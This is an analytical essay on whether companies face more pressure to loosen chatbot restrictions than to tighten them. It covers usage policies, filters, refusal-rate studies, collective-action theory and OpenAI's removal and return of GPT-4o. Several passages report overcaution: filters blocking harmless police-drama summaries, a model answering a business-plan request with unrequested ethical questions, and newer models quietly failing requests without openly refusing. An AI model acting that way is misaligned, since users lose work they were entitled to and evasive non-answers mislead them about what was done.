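# Why pressure on deployed AI restrictions may be asymmetric toward permissiveness

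## What it means to loosen or tighten a chatbot's restrictions

An AI chatbot is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests written in ordinary language. The companies behind the best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, forbid some uses, train the model to decline some requests, and block some answers before the user sees them. They keep changing these restrictions after release, sometimes loosening them to allow more and sometimes tightening them to allow less.

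One argument is that companies face more pressure to loosen a chatbot's restrictions than to tighten them, because the people who want a restriction removed are louder, easier to measure and more likely to leave than the people who benefit from it. Companies would therefore remove restrictions more readily than they add them. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a restriction, what counts as a change, and exactly what the argument claims.

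### Where the restrictions sit

A restriction is any rule, trained behaviour, filter or access limit that stops a deployed AI system from doing something a user asks for. Restrictions operate at five layers, and different people control each layer.

The most visible layer is the usage policy, a public document that tells customers what they may not do with the product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits customers from using its services for academic dishonesty, real-money gambling or political campaigning. The company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, though OpenAI gave about a month's notice of its latest version, which is dated 21 October 2026 and took effect on 20 November. Outsiders can compare the old and new versions, and OpenAI keeps a public changelog that goes back to February 2021. Private exceptions are harder to see. OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by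 case, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to write different terms into its contracts with some government customers.

A policy binds people but does not by itself change what the software does. To change the software's behaviour, developers train the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI describes the behaviour it is aiming for in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from research, product, safety, legal and other departments approves the final text. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so the current model may not yet match it. Training can also accidentally produce behaviour that contradicts the Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the version released in October 2026 with its predecessor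 and found the two close in philosophy and practice. Readers can make such comparisons themselves, but finding out how the deployed model behaves requires testing it.

OpenAI shares control of some trained limits with users and app developers. Under the Spec, they can change defaults but not hard rules. App developers therefore set restrictions too, and OpenAI has given them ready-made instructions for protecting teenagers, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes.

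A filter is a program, separate from the model, that scans the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classes as dangerous. The company can retune or replace it without retraining the model, so filters may be the fastest layer to change. Anthropic calls its filters real-time safeguards and notes that running into one does not in itself indicate a violation, so the company evidently expects them to block some permitted requests. A user who meets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

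Age and identity checks make a restriction depend on who is asking. In October 2025, OpenAI was using an outside firm, Yoti, that asks for a photograph or an identity document, and was building a system to predict users' ages, while its own position shifted between teenage safety and adult content, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). Laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243 also shape these checks. Checks can loosen restrictions too, as when security and life-science professionals apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards. Restrictions can change quickly. When OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give teenagers less information about weapons, it expected to begin within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence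 Safeguards* (2026). Adults would not see most of these changes from their own accounts, although some of the new limits apply at any age, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

The company also decides which models users can select and which one is the default, and it can change either overnight. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, measured how much models from one company can differ. They took 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, told each model to repeat each page, and counted how often it refused. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%. On the face of it, moving users from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would cut refusals by about two-thirds without any change in policy.

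About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the page as the reason, against 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models have a refusal rate a little above 1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages. They also didn't count answers that failed to do what the user asked but didn't openly refuse, which they found increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. So the gap between the two models could be smaller than it looks, and some of it may be a change in how a model refuses.

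Outsiders can notice an unannounced change only if someone was already asking the same questions before it happened. The team could catch such changes because it repeated its test every two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat two pages on abortion that it had repeated before, and GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject went up soon afterwards. To check whether this was chance, the team sent GPT-4.1 the main abortion page another 100 times and got 88 open refusals and 12 evasions. GPT-4.1 never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers in 100 tries. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion, and Dai and colleagues could only guess at the cause. OpenAI's filter should be easy to alter, yet it was the only one of the five systems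 they tracked that held steady.

### Loosening, tightening and over-refusal

Loosening is a change after release that lets a system do more of what users ask for. Suppose a chatbot's owner barred all lobbying, so the chatbot declined to draft a letter urging a councillor to vote for a bus lane. If the owner now lets it draft the letter, the owner has loosened a restriction. OpenAI announced a broader loosening in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), where it committed itself to letting people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping guardrails against real harm.

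Tightening a chatbot's restrictions means changing them after release in a way that lets the chatbot do less. For example, last month the chatbot told a fourteen-year-old how to load a particular hunting rifle, but this month it suggests asking an instructor.

"Loosening" and "tightening" describe the direction of a change without judging it, but "over-refusal" implies a mistake, because it means refusing a request that was harmless or worth answering. For example, a filter might block a plot summary of a police drama because it includes a murder. Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial number of Wikipedia's descriptions of police series as violent. OpenAI's own examples of what its models should avoid include a milder case, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and gets a list of ethical questions to consider first. Calling either case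 a mistake means deciding that the request deserved a straight answer, and people will agree about the police drama more easily than about the tobacco company.

One update can loosen restrictions in one area and tighten them in another. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign material after users objected that it hindered policy research and civic education. The same revision added a section prohibiting attacks on computers and networks, and it kept the ban on targeting individual voters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compared that text with the next revision, in force since 12 November 2026, and found that the new one dropped the blanket version of the voter-targeting ban too. The new revision also removed automatically generated media content from the list of high-risk uses that require human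 review. But it added a rule against using networks of fake sites to steer what search engines and AI systems answer. Anthropic may also now act against a customer when it suspects a violation, whereas under the old wording it acted when it learned of one.

People can disagree about whether such an update loosens or tightens restrictions. Rijo treats the rule on fake sites as a new ban, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications and maintains that the company already prohibited networks of fabricated news sites under rules scattered across several sections. Two of the four changes listed in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) are also clarifications, and another requires services that pass on access to OpenAI's models to get approval. Anyone counting loosenings against tightenings has to go rule by rule and decide how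 to count a clarification that some customers will experience as a new limit.

### Three claims in the word "asymmetry"

Someone who calls the situation asymmetric may mean that companies face more pressure to loosen restrictions than to tighten them, or that loosening happens more often. Or they may mean that restrictions end up weaker, so that after some years the system does more of what users ask than it did at release. These may well occur together, but each can be true without the others.

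Suppose the owner of a chatbot for pharmacists receives two hundred complaints a week about refused questions on dosage and two about answers that went too far. These pressures are very unequal, but the owner cannot afford to retrain the model, so its restrictions have not loosened.

Suppose the owner of a homework chatbot loosens nine small restrictions over a year, allowing things such as rude limericks and the plots of horror films, and adds one large restriction by blocking practical chemistry altogether. Pupils and parents push equally hard overall, the pupils in many small campaigns and the parents in one big one. The owner loosens restrictions nine times as often as they tighten them, but the chatbot still refuses more at the end of the year than it did at the start.

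A chatbot can become more permissive overall even when the pressure and the number of changes are equal in both directions, because one change can affect more questions than another. Suppose the owner of a recipe assistant allows all questions about alcohol after one complaint, and after an equally forceful complaint blocks a single substitution that is dangerous for people with allergies. The assistant now answers many more questions than before.

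None of the three claims implies that restrictions end up too weak, which can only be judged against a standard for how strict they should be. Suppose a chatbot at launch declines every question containing the word "poison", including those from parents whose child has just swallowed a berry. Users complain, hardly anyone defends the rule, and the company relaxes it in five steps. The pressures were unequal, every change was a loosening, and the restriction is weaker than it was, but the product is better and quite possibly safer. A company might also release a chatbot with almost no restrictions, face no pressure from anyone, change nothing, and be too lax throughout. We would need evidence to tell whether real chatbots started out too cautious.

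### The argument in numbered form

The case for asymmetry rests on five forces, each of which supplies a premise.

1. A restriction places a heavy cost on a few people who know about it, while the cost of lifting it spreads thinly over many who mostly do not. The few therefore have more reason to press the company. This counts toward the conclusion only if the costs really do fall that way round, and if the people who bear the heavy ones have some way of reaching the company.

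2. Heavy users, the small share of users who account for much of the use, make many of the complaints, and they complain mainly about refusals. Companies must also give weight to the number of complaints or to the custom of those who make them. If heavy users objected to laxity just as often, their influence would have no particular direction.

3. Companies judge product changes by engagement metrics, meaning counts of use or approval such as how many people return each day, and these improve when a restriction goes. For the premise to matter, the metrics have to carry real weight in deciding what the company releases. Harm from the looser version must also fail to pull the same numbers down during the period the company looks at.

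4. Users who dislike a restriction can move to a rival chatbot that lacks it. Switching has to be cheap, and refusals have to be a reason people actually switch, alongside price and quality. Fewer customers must leave in search of something stricter.

5. A prevented harm leaves no event to observe, while a refusal leaves an annoyed user. Invisibility alone is not enough here, because the good that a refused answer would have done is hard to see as well. The prevented harm has to be the harder of the two to see, and the company has to lack a decent substitute measure of it.

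The conclusion is that, after a chatbot is released, the pressures to loosen its restrictions are stronger or steadier than the pressures to tighten them, whatever the right level of restriction may be.

This conclusion is only about pressure. It implies that companies loosen restrictions more often than they tighten them only if they yield to pressure roughly in proportion to its strength. For restrictions to become weaker overall, the tightenings must also not be large enough to cancel the loosenings.

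The premises also overlap. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day, meets a refusal, complains and then cancels the subscription is an example of the first four, so it would be easy to count that one person's annoyance four times. Lastly, the conclusion compares the pressure to loosen restrictions with the pressure to tighten them, but the premises mostly describe the pressure to loosen. Lawsuits, regulators and bad press push companies to tighten, and if that pressure is strong enough, the conclusion could be false even if all five premises are true.

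## Who bears the cost of a restriction and who bears the cost of lifting it

The first premise in the case for asymmetry is that a restriction burdens a few people heavily, while lifting it harms many people slightly. This premise draws on the work of two scholars. The economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups press for what they want and others don't, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government policies by who benefits and who bears the burden. Both were writing about lobbies and legislatures, and their theories only partly apply to a chatbot company.

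### Why large groups often fail to act

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that people in large groups usually won't act together on a common interest, even if they all agree on the aim. Suppose a million taxpayers would each save $50 a year if the government abolished a wasteful subsidy. A taxpayer who campaigned for a month would give up a month of their own time and barely change the odds of success, and would save the $50 anyway if other people did the work. Each taxpayer is therefore better off not campaigning, and the subsidy stays in place.

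Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member would gain more from success than the whole campaign costs, because that member has a reason to pay for all of it. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops contributing, so they may cooperate. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any single member helps. Olson expected a latent group to do nothing unless someone forces its members to contribute or offers contributors something that other people don't get. For example, farmers who joined the early American Farm Bureau got technical advice and priority access to the local agricultural agent.

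Olson used this to explain why a single industry so often gets a tariff or a tax loophole at the expense of millions of consumers. An industry may contain only a handful of firms, each with a lot at stake. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers shared vital interests but had no comparable organisation.

### Who gains and who pays

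Wilson's theory considers winners and losers together. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he developed it more fully in a 1980 book, after sending students into government agencies to test whether regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. *The Study of American Government* (Wilson, DiIulio and Bose, 2017) restates the theory as a table of four kinds of politics.

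| | Many people pay a little | A few people pay a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people gain a little** | Majoritarian politics (Social Security) | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety rules) |
| **A few people gain a lot** | Client politics (farm price supports) | Interest group politics (compulsory notice of factory closures) |

American farm price supports are an example of client politics because farmers benefit while shoppers pay a little more for food, mostly without knowing it. With car safety rules, the public benefited and manufacturers paid, at least at first. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because it usually needs a policy entrepreneur, someone who acts for an unorganised or indifferent majority.

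The table lists perceived costs and benefits, which may differ from the real ones. People also ask whether a group deserves what it gets. American tobacco growers kept their price supports more easily when voters thought of them simply as farmers than after voters began to worry about smoking. The table predicts only what kinds of coalition will form, not which side will win.

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes Wilson's scheme as classifying changes in policy, so the same restriction can fall into one category when it is lifted and another when it is imposed. Lifting it gives a few users a large benefit and spreads the cost over everyone else, which is client politics. Imposing it takes something away from those users and spreads the benefit over everyone else, which is entrepreneurial politics. In Wilson's terms, the premise is that loosening a restriction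 is politically easier than tightening it.

One weakness of the parallel is that a company can impose a restriction on its chatbot overnight, and users can only object afterwards. The American system, by contrast, gives a determined minority so many chances to block a bill that Wilson and his co-authors find it remarkable that laws of the entrepreneurial kind ever pass.

### Ten dollars each against four cents each

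Suppose a chatbot refuses to do something that 100,000 of its users would each value at $10 a month. Lifting the restriction would give them $1 million a month in benefits, but it would add $2 million a month in expected harm, which weighs how bad the harm would be by how likely it is. The risk falls evenly on 50 million people, so each bears 4 cents a month. Lifting the restriction would therefore cause a net loss of $1 million a month.

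But nobody has much financial reason to defend the restriction. To someone who values an hour at $15, the users' $10 is worth 40 minutes of effort every month, and 4 cents is worth less than ten seconds. For most of the 50 million, the time it takes to read a news story about the change is worth more than the 4 cents they would lose.

This case doesn't quite fit Olson's theory. By Olson's test, 100,000 people with $10 each at stake are a latent group too. None of them would pay for a campaign, because each would get the function back if the others succeeded. If only size mattered, both groups would stay silent and the restriction would stay in place unchallenged.

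A large group of users may still push back against a restriction if some members have much more at stake than others. If 5,000 of the 100,000 users work for one accounting firm, the restriction costs that firm $50,000 a month, which is enough to justify sending someone to argue with the chatbot's owner. If the firm succeeded, the other 95,000 would benefit without doing anything. Olson noticed this pattern in small groups, where the member with the most at stake tends to do the work for the rest.

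The other is that complaining takes almost no effort. Olson allowed for a threshold below which people ignore the time or money an action takes, and put voting and signing petitions below it for many people. Clicking a thumbs-down button takes similarly little effort. Olson illustrated the threshold with Samuel Johnson's view that the English of the eighteenth century would not give twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would vote for them by twenty to one if a vote were enough.

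The 50 million could complain with a click just as easily, but they have no sign that anything has happened. A user who is refused learns immediately that the restriction exists and what it kept them from doing, whereas no one tells bystanders that their risk of fraud went up slightly this month. The premise therefore still holds, but it depends more on who knows about the harm than on who can organise. The resulting pressure is also weaker than the kind Olson had in mind, because a company can ignore a stream of complaints more easily than a lobby with staff and money.

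### The same harm before and after it happens

The 4 cents is an average, and hardly anyone will lose 4 cents. Suppose the $2 million a month comes from a disaster that happens once every five months on average and does $10 million of damage to one family. In any given month, each of the 50 million people has a 1 in 250 million chance of belonging to that family, so the expected loss per person is $10 million divided by 250 million, or 4 cents.

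After the disaster, one family has lost $10 million and everyone else has lost nothing. The family has a million times as much at stake as a user who goes without a function worth $10. Olson wrote that a large firm with a political interest all its own is a "group of one", which has no free riders, and the family is now in much the same position. Journalists will want to tell its story, and it may well have a lawyer, as the families who have sued chatbot companies do.

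In this case, the risk of lifting the restriction is spread across many people beforehand, but the harm later falls on particular families. This still helps the people who want the restriction lifted, because the company decides before anyone knows which families will be harmed. Users also complain every month, whereas a family comes forward two or three times a year. The example therefore supports the claim that pressure to loosen the restriction is steadier than pressure to keep it, but not necessarily that it is stronger, because a single family could put more pressure on the company than 100,000 mildly annoyed users.

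However, the result depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that lifting the restriction instead makes spam a little more convincing, and that 50 million people each actually lose about 4 cents a month in wasted time. The total is the same $2 million, but no family comes forward, because nobody has lost enough to notice. Much the same is true of a severe harm that nobody can trace to the chatbot. The premise is therefore strongest for small, scattered or untraceable harms and weakest for a death that a chat log links to the chatbot.

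Risk may also be less evenly spread than the example assumes. If all $2 million fell on 500,000 people who knew they were at risk, each would bear $4 a month, which is comparable to the users' $10. Parents of troubled teenagers are plausibly such a group. They can recognise the risk before anything goes wrong, and some already belong to schools and associations through which they could organise.

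The history of American toxic waste policy fits the idea that a harm becomes a political issue only after people have suffered it. Most legislators paid little attention to hazardous waste until 1977, when chemicals from the Love Canal dump in New York State leaked into people's gardens and drove them from their homes. In 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme, which taxed oil and chemical companies that had previously received tax breaks. Wilson, DiIulio and Bose treat this as a shift from client politics to entrepreneurial politics. But a dozen years later, the programme had cleaned up only a few of the 1,300 sites it had first targeted.

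### Customers, bystanders and the company

The people who want a function are often the same people it endangers, unlike in the example so far. Suppose the function is detailed advice on combining medicines, and the 100,000 users bear all of the expected harm themselves. Each gains $10 a month from the function but bears $20 a month in expected harm. If they understood this, they would want to keep the restriction, and the company would hear from the people whose interests are at stake. But they may notice the refusals and underestimate the risk. That would be a problem of poor information and would have little to do with diffuse costs.

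Harm to third parties fits the premise much better. Someone who loses money to a scam letter written with a chatbot may never have used one. Such a person cannot cancel a subscription or press a feedback button, and does not appear in the company's customer satisfaction data. Third parties can pressure the company only through courts, newspapers or governments. Children who use a chatbot are an intermediate case, because their parents may object on their behalf without having accounts themselves.

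Experts see a similar mismatch in AI as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, from false information to cyberattacks. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper calls this a form of moral hazard, where the people who could prevent a harm are not the ones who would suffer it. These are opinions about AI in general, and they don't show how any company decides on a particular restriction. Because the experts also counted users as vulnerable, the line between customers who gain and bystanders who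 lose is less sharp than the 4-cent example suggests.

The example leaves out the company's own revenue, which may matter more than anything the users do. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 frustrated users would cancel a $20 monthly subscription over the restriction. Keeping the restriction would then cost the company $200,000 a month. That is only a fifth of what the function is worth to users, but the whole loss falls on one party, so there is no free-rider problem. The firms Olson described had to hire someone in Washington to lobby for what they wanted, whereas an AI company sets its own restrictions.

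Revenue is therefore one of the concentrated benefits of lifting the restriction. But the company may also bear some of the harm, through damages, lost customers or the cost of dealing with regulators. In the example, lifting the restriction is profitable if the company expects to bear less than a tenth of the $2 million in harm. If it expects to bear more, it has a financial reason to keep the restriction, even though the 50 million people never complain. Whether the premise holds in practice may depend more on the share of the harm the company bears than on the number of people on each side.

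When governments write the rules, the few companies with leading chatbots are the kind of small group Olson expected to organise well. But he added that an industry tends to win on narrow questions nobody else is following, and that business does much less well once an issue divides the whole country, because it then faces other large organisations. His example was the National Association of Manufacturers, which spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed.

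### How scattered people have won anyway

The main objection to this argument is that American environmental rules grew stricter over several decades. Olson's theory implies that polluters should have won, because clean air is worth a little to everyone and expensive for a few polluters. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, concluded that Olson's model was "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete".

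Conviction is part of what it left out. Environmental groups attracted some members with calendars and discounts, and relied at first on foundation grants, but in the long run they depended on small donations from people who wanted to save a forest or defeat a politician. Wilson called such motives purposive incentives. Talented staff also kept working for very low pay because of them. When asked how environmentalists could compete with well-paid industry lobbyists, one Sierra Club employee replied that "they're mercenaries and we're true believers".

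Conviction can also work in the other direction. If the members of Keep4o, a campaign to stop OpenAI withdrawing an older ChatGPT model, had each considered only their private gain, they would have had no more reason to organise than taxpayers do.

Environmental groups also found that they could pressure Congress without organising the public. They copied a method from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who would label a vote in Congress anti-consumer. Newspapers would repeat the label, and election candidates would use it against the member who had cast the vote. After this had worked a few times, the threat was enough. The environmentalists' version was a list of the worst legislators, called the Dirty Dozen. Reformers also wrote strict deadlines into environmental laws and gave citizens the right to sue, so that people could defend the rules after public attention had moved on.

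They sometimes had help from businesses that stood to gain. Melnick borrows the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for these alliances, because both groups favor closing bars on Sundays. For example, producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists in 1977 to support a rule on cleaning power-station smoke, though the obvious alternatives were better for the environment. Melnick thinks businesses were usually the junior partners and could not have won such fights alone. An AI company that had already paid for age checks might likewise welcome a law that forced its rivals to buy them.

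Child-safety groups are well placed to do for chatbots what Ralph Nader did for car safety. They speak for children, who cannot organise themselves and who almost everyone thinks deserve protection, and a single story is enough to describe the harm. ChatGPT's new limits on what it tells teenagers about weapons are what one would expect if these groups had influence. But the limits are weak evidence of that influence, because lawsuits and new legislation could have led to the same change without these groups.

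Campaigners also have less leverage over an AI company than Nader had over a senator. Voters cannot remove the head of a company, so campaigners have to work through legislators, courts, newspapers or customers. Even if they succeed, they will not help everyone who bears a diffuse risk. For example, the future victims of a slightly better scam have nothing obvious in common and no one whose job is to speak for them. Advocacy may therefore produce strict rules about children and leave the pressure to loosen other restrictions largely unopposed.

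Public opinion can make up for weak organisation, but only if people care enough to act on it. Melnick reports that in 1989 about 70% of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high and that improvement must continue whatever the cost. In 1994 almost half thought the laws did not go far enough, and less than a fifth thought they went too far. Voters gave the Republicans control of Congress that year. By early 1996, after the new majority had attacked environmental programmes, Republican pollsters were warning that this was badly hurting the party. Public support for the programmes already existed, but it turned into political pressure only when they were visibly threatened.

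A large majority in favour of stricter AI rules would put little pressure on a company if they ranked the subject below prices, jobs and health care. Shandler (2026) distinguishes support from salience, and studies corporate scandals as moments that can raise both at once. In the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, Pepper Culpepper of Oxford and Taeku Lee of Harvard discuss their finding that scandals often mobilise the public against big business. That anger has a mixed record of producing new policy, especially in the United States. A chatbot company, however, can respond to a scandal without waiting for a legislature.

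## Heavy users and whose complaints are heard

Most users never complain about a chatbot, even though doing so takes almost no effort. The second premise in the case for asymmetry is that the people who do complain are mostly heavy users and object mainly to refusals. If so, a company that listens to its users will keep hearing demands for fewer restrictions, whatever the quiet majority thinks. OpenAI's two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, are a good test of how much those demands achieve.

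### A few people write most of the posts

Participation inequality is the tendency for a small share of a group to make most of its contributions. In 2006, the web-usability consultant Jakob Nielsen summarized it as the 90-9-1 rule: in a typical online community, 90% of people only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% write most of the posts. These figures are approximate and vary between sites.

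Suppose a chatbot with a million users starts refusing questions about drug doses. 990,000 users approve or don't care, and 10,000 object, including 200 who post about it five times a day. The employees who read the posts see a thousand objections a day and hardly any approval, even though 99% of users don't object.

### Losing a function and never having had it

People usually mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included this tendency, called loss aversion, in their 1979 theory of how people choose under risk. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much money to give it up as other students would pay for one. Later experimenters have shrunk this gap by changing the procedure.

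Suppose the owner of a chatbot for novelists is considering whether to allow scenes of torture. Each user would value them at $10 a month, but allowing them would cost the owner $15 a month per user in legal risk and bad press. The owner counts a dollar of goodwill as a dollar of income, so he keeps them banned. A rival allowed such scenes before anyone had estimated the $15 cost. If the rival's users would feel the loss twice as strongly as other people would feel the gain, banning the scenes would cost $20 in goodwill to save $15, so the rival keeps allowing them. The two companies have the same kind of users and face the same harm, but their rules differ because the rival started with a looser one.

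Participation inequality makes this worse for the rival. Most of the complaints it reads would come from the people with the most to lose, such as a user halfway through a violent trilogy, so it may think the average loss is well above $20. The first owner gets very few complaints, because people rarely campaign for a function they have never used. Tightening a restriction can therefore draw more complaints than never having loosened it.

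Loss aversion by itself favours whatever rule is already in place. A parent who relies on a filter, for example, loses something when the company lifts it. Loss aversion favours permissiveness only because people notice a new refusal more easily than a lost protection.

Even people who don't care for a product may resent losing part of it. In October 2026, Google withdrew its newer Gemini models from free users and its Pro models from subscribers who pay $4.99 a month. Walker (2026), in *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*, reported that many readers of the technology site Android Authority dislike AI, but that far more disliked Google taking away features they already had. Readers chose whether to answer the poll, and Google had cut access to models without changing what the models would refuse.

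### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) noted that there was no transition period, and users could no longer select the older models once their accounts received GPT-5. Developers who built their own products on GPT-4o kept their access.

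The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. The loss of GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that users complained about GPT-5's tone and broken work routines, and that some announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. That same day, Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers on the $20 Plus plan and to watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it.

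By 12 August, all paying users could select GPT-4o again without changing their settings, but free users did not get the model back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

OpenAI responded to the complaints about as quickly as a company could, but several things made this easy. It was still running GPT-4o for developers, so it only had to put the model back in a menu. GPT-5 also had a bad launch. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each request failed for part of the rollout, and Altman admitted that this made the new model seem much less capable, so some of the people asking for GPT-4o may have just wanted a product that worked.

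OpenAI paid particular attention to heavy users, though most users never reach usage limits. Altman doubled the GPT-5 usage limits for Plus subscribers and agreed that there should be some unlimited option for heavy users of ChatGPT.

### Who took part in the campaign

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest by collecting public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 of them (28.1%), twice the combined total of the 208 accounts that posted only once. The busiest account posted 79 times in nine days. Of the replies in the sample, 39% went to Altman's account.

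Two researchers read every post for signs of reliance on the model. They found emotional attachment in about 27% of posts and dependence for work or other practical purposes in about 13%. Some posts showed both. One user lost a "partner" in a creative business, and another wanted to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. More than half the posts fitted none of the researchers' categories.

Lai also found that the way OpenAI made the change seemed to affect whether users demanded rights or a say in the decision. Such demands appeared in 52% of posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", and in about 15% of posts that used weaker terms or none. But only 31 posts used the coercive terms, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to choose them.

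The sample covers one platform and one language. It also includes only people who used a campaign's hashtag, so it cannot show how many users were glad to see GPT-4o go. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. An English-only sample may therefore understate how attached the campaigners were, although Naito's sample is small and also came mostly from X.

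Wu followed the campaign for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, excluding replies and reposts. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts by subject, reasons given and demands made. So far Wu has checked only the sorting by reasons, comparing it with the judgments of other models and one person on a sample of 200 posts, so the percentages for demands are rough.

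By either count, the campaigners were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Willison put weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, so fewer than one in 100,000 posted under the hashtag in Wu's eight months. Neither study measured how much the posters used ChatGPT, so the link between heavy use and heavy complaining is an inference. Someone who writes 79 posts about a model probably uses it a lot, and many posts described long-standing habits of use.

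### Why the second protest failed

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posts under the hashtag rose quickly and peaked for the eight months around the day of the retirement. OpenAI went ahead anyway. The first attempt had ended differently, which suggests that the volume of complaints did not decide the outcome.

OpenAI's stated reason was that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not specify whether it meant 0.1% of all users or only of paying ones, who alone could choose the model. If it meant all users, 0.1% of 700 million is 700,000 people, more than a hundred times the number of accounts that posted. If one in twenty users paid, those 700,000 were 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o.

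OpenAI had also helped reduce GPT-4o's use by making GPT-5 the default and keeping GPT-4o from free users. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who valued GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to keep choosing it. Still, the second removal affected far fewer people than the first, which took away the model most people had been using the day before.

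OpenAI also had better substitutes by then. It had given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and said feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This would satisfy people who just wanted a friendlier tone, but not someone who regarded GPT-4o as a particular companion. Among the posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% argued that nothing else could adequately replace it. People who were happy with GPT-5.2 had no reason to post, so the percentage doesn't measure how many users accepted it.

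The two weeks' notice doesn't seem to have calmed the protest, since posting increased after the announcement. It may have given campaigners time to organise, but it also gave other people time to move their work to another model, which could have kept them from cancelling. About 12% of the posts that made demands asked for a fairer transition, including longer notice or better substitutes. Altman had promised "plenty" of notice, but some campaigners evidently thought two weeks was too short.

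Lawsuits may also have mattered. In November 2025, families and users filed seven suits in California that blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. Keeping the model would have meant continuing to supply the product named in those suits. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them, but a company would have good legal reasons not to. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

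All these things changed between August and February, so we can't separate their effects from one case. The usage figures and the new substitutes could explain the decision even without the lawsuits. In August, OpenAI had reason to think the people posting spoke for many silent customers, some of whom were cancelling. By February, it had six months of data on how many people chose the model. A vocal minority is probably most powerful when a company can't tell how many others agree.

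### How much of the dispute was about restrictions

The campaign was mainly about access to a model, and only partly about what a model would refuse. Wu looked at the posts that contained specific demands, some of which contained more than one. Of these posts, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for continued access to GPT-4o, and about 21% opposed changes to the model's behaviour. That last category covers safety mechanisms and the switching of sensitive conversations to another model, but also other system adjustments.

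People who preferred the older model also did not necessarily want one that refused less. Dai and colleagues found, using Wikipedia pages, that GPT-5 openly refused less often than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI also withdrew from ChatGPT in August 2025.

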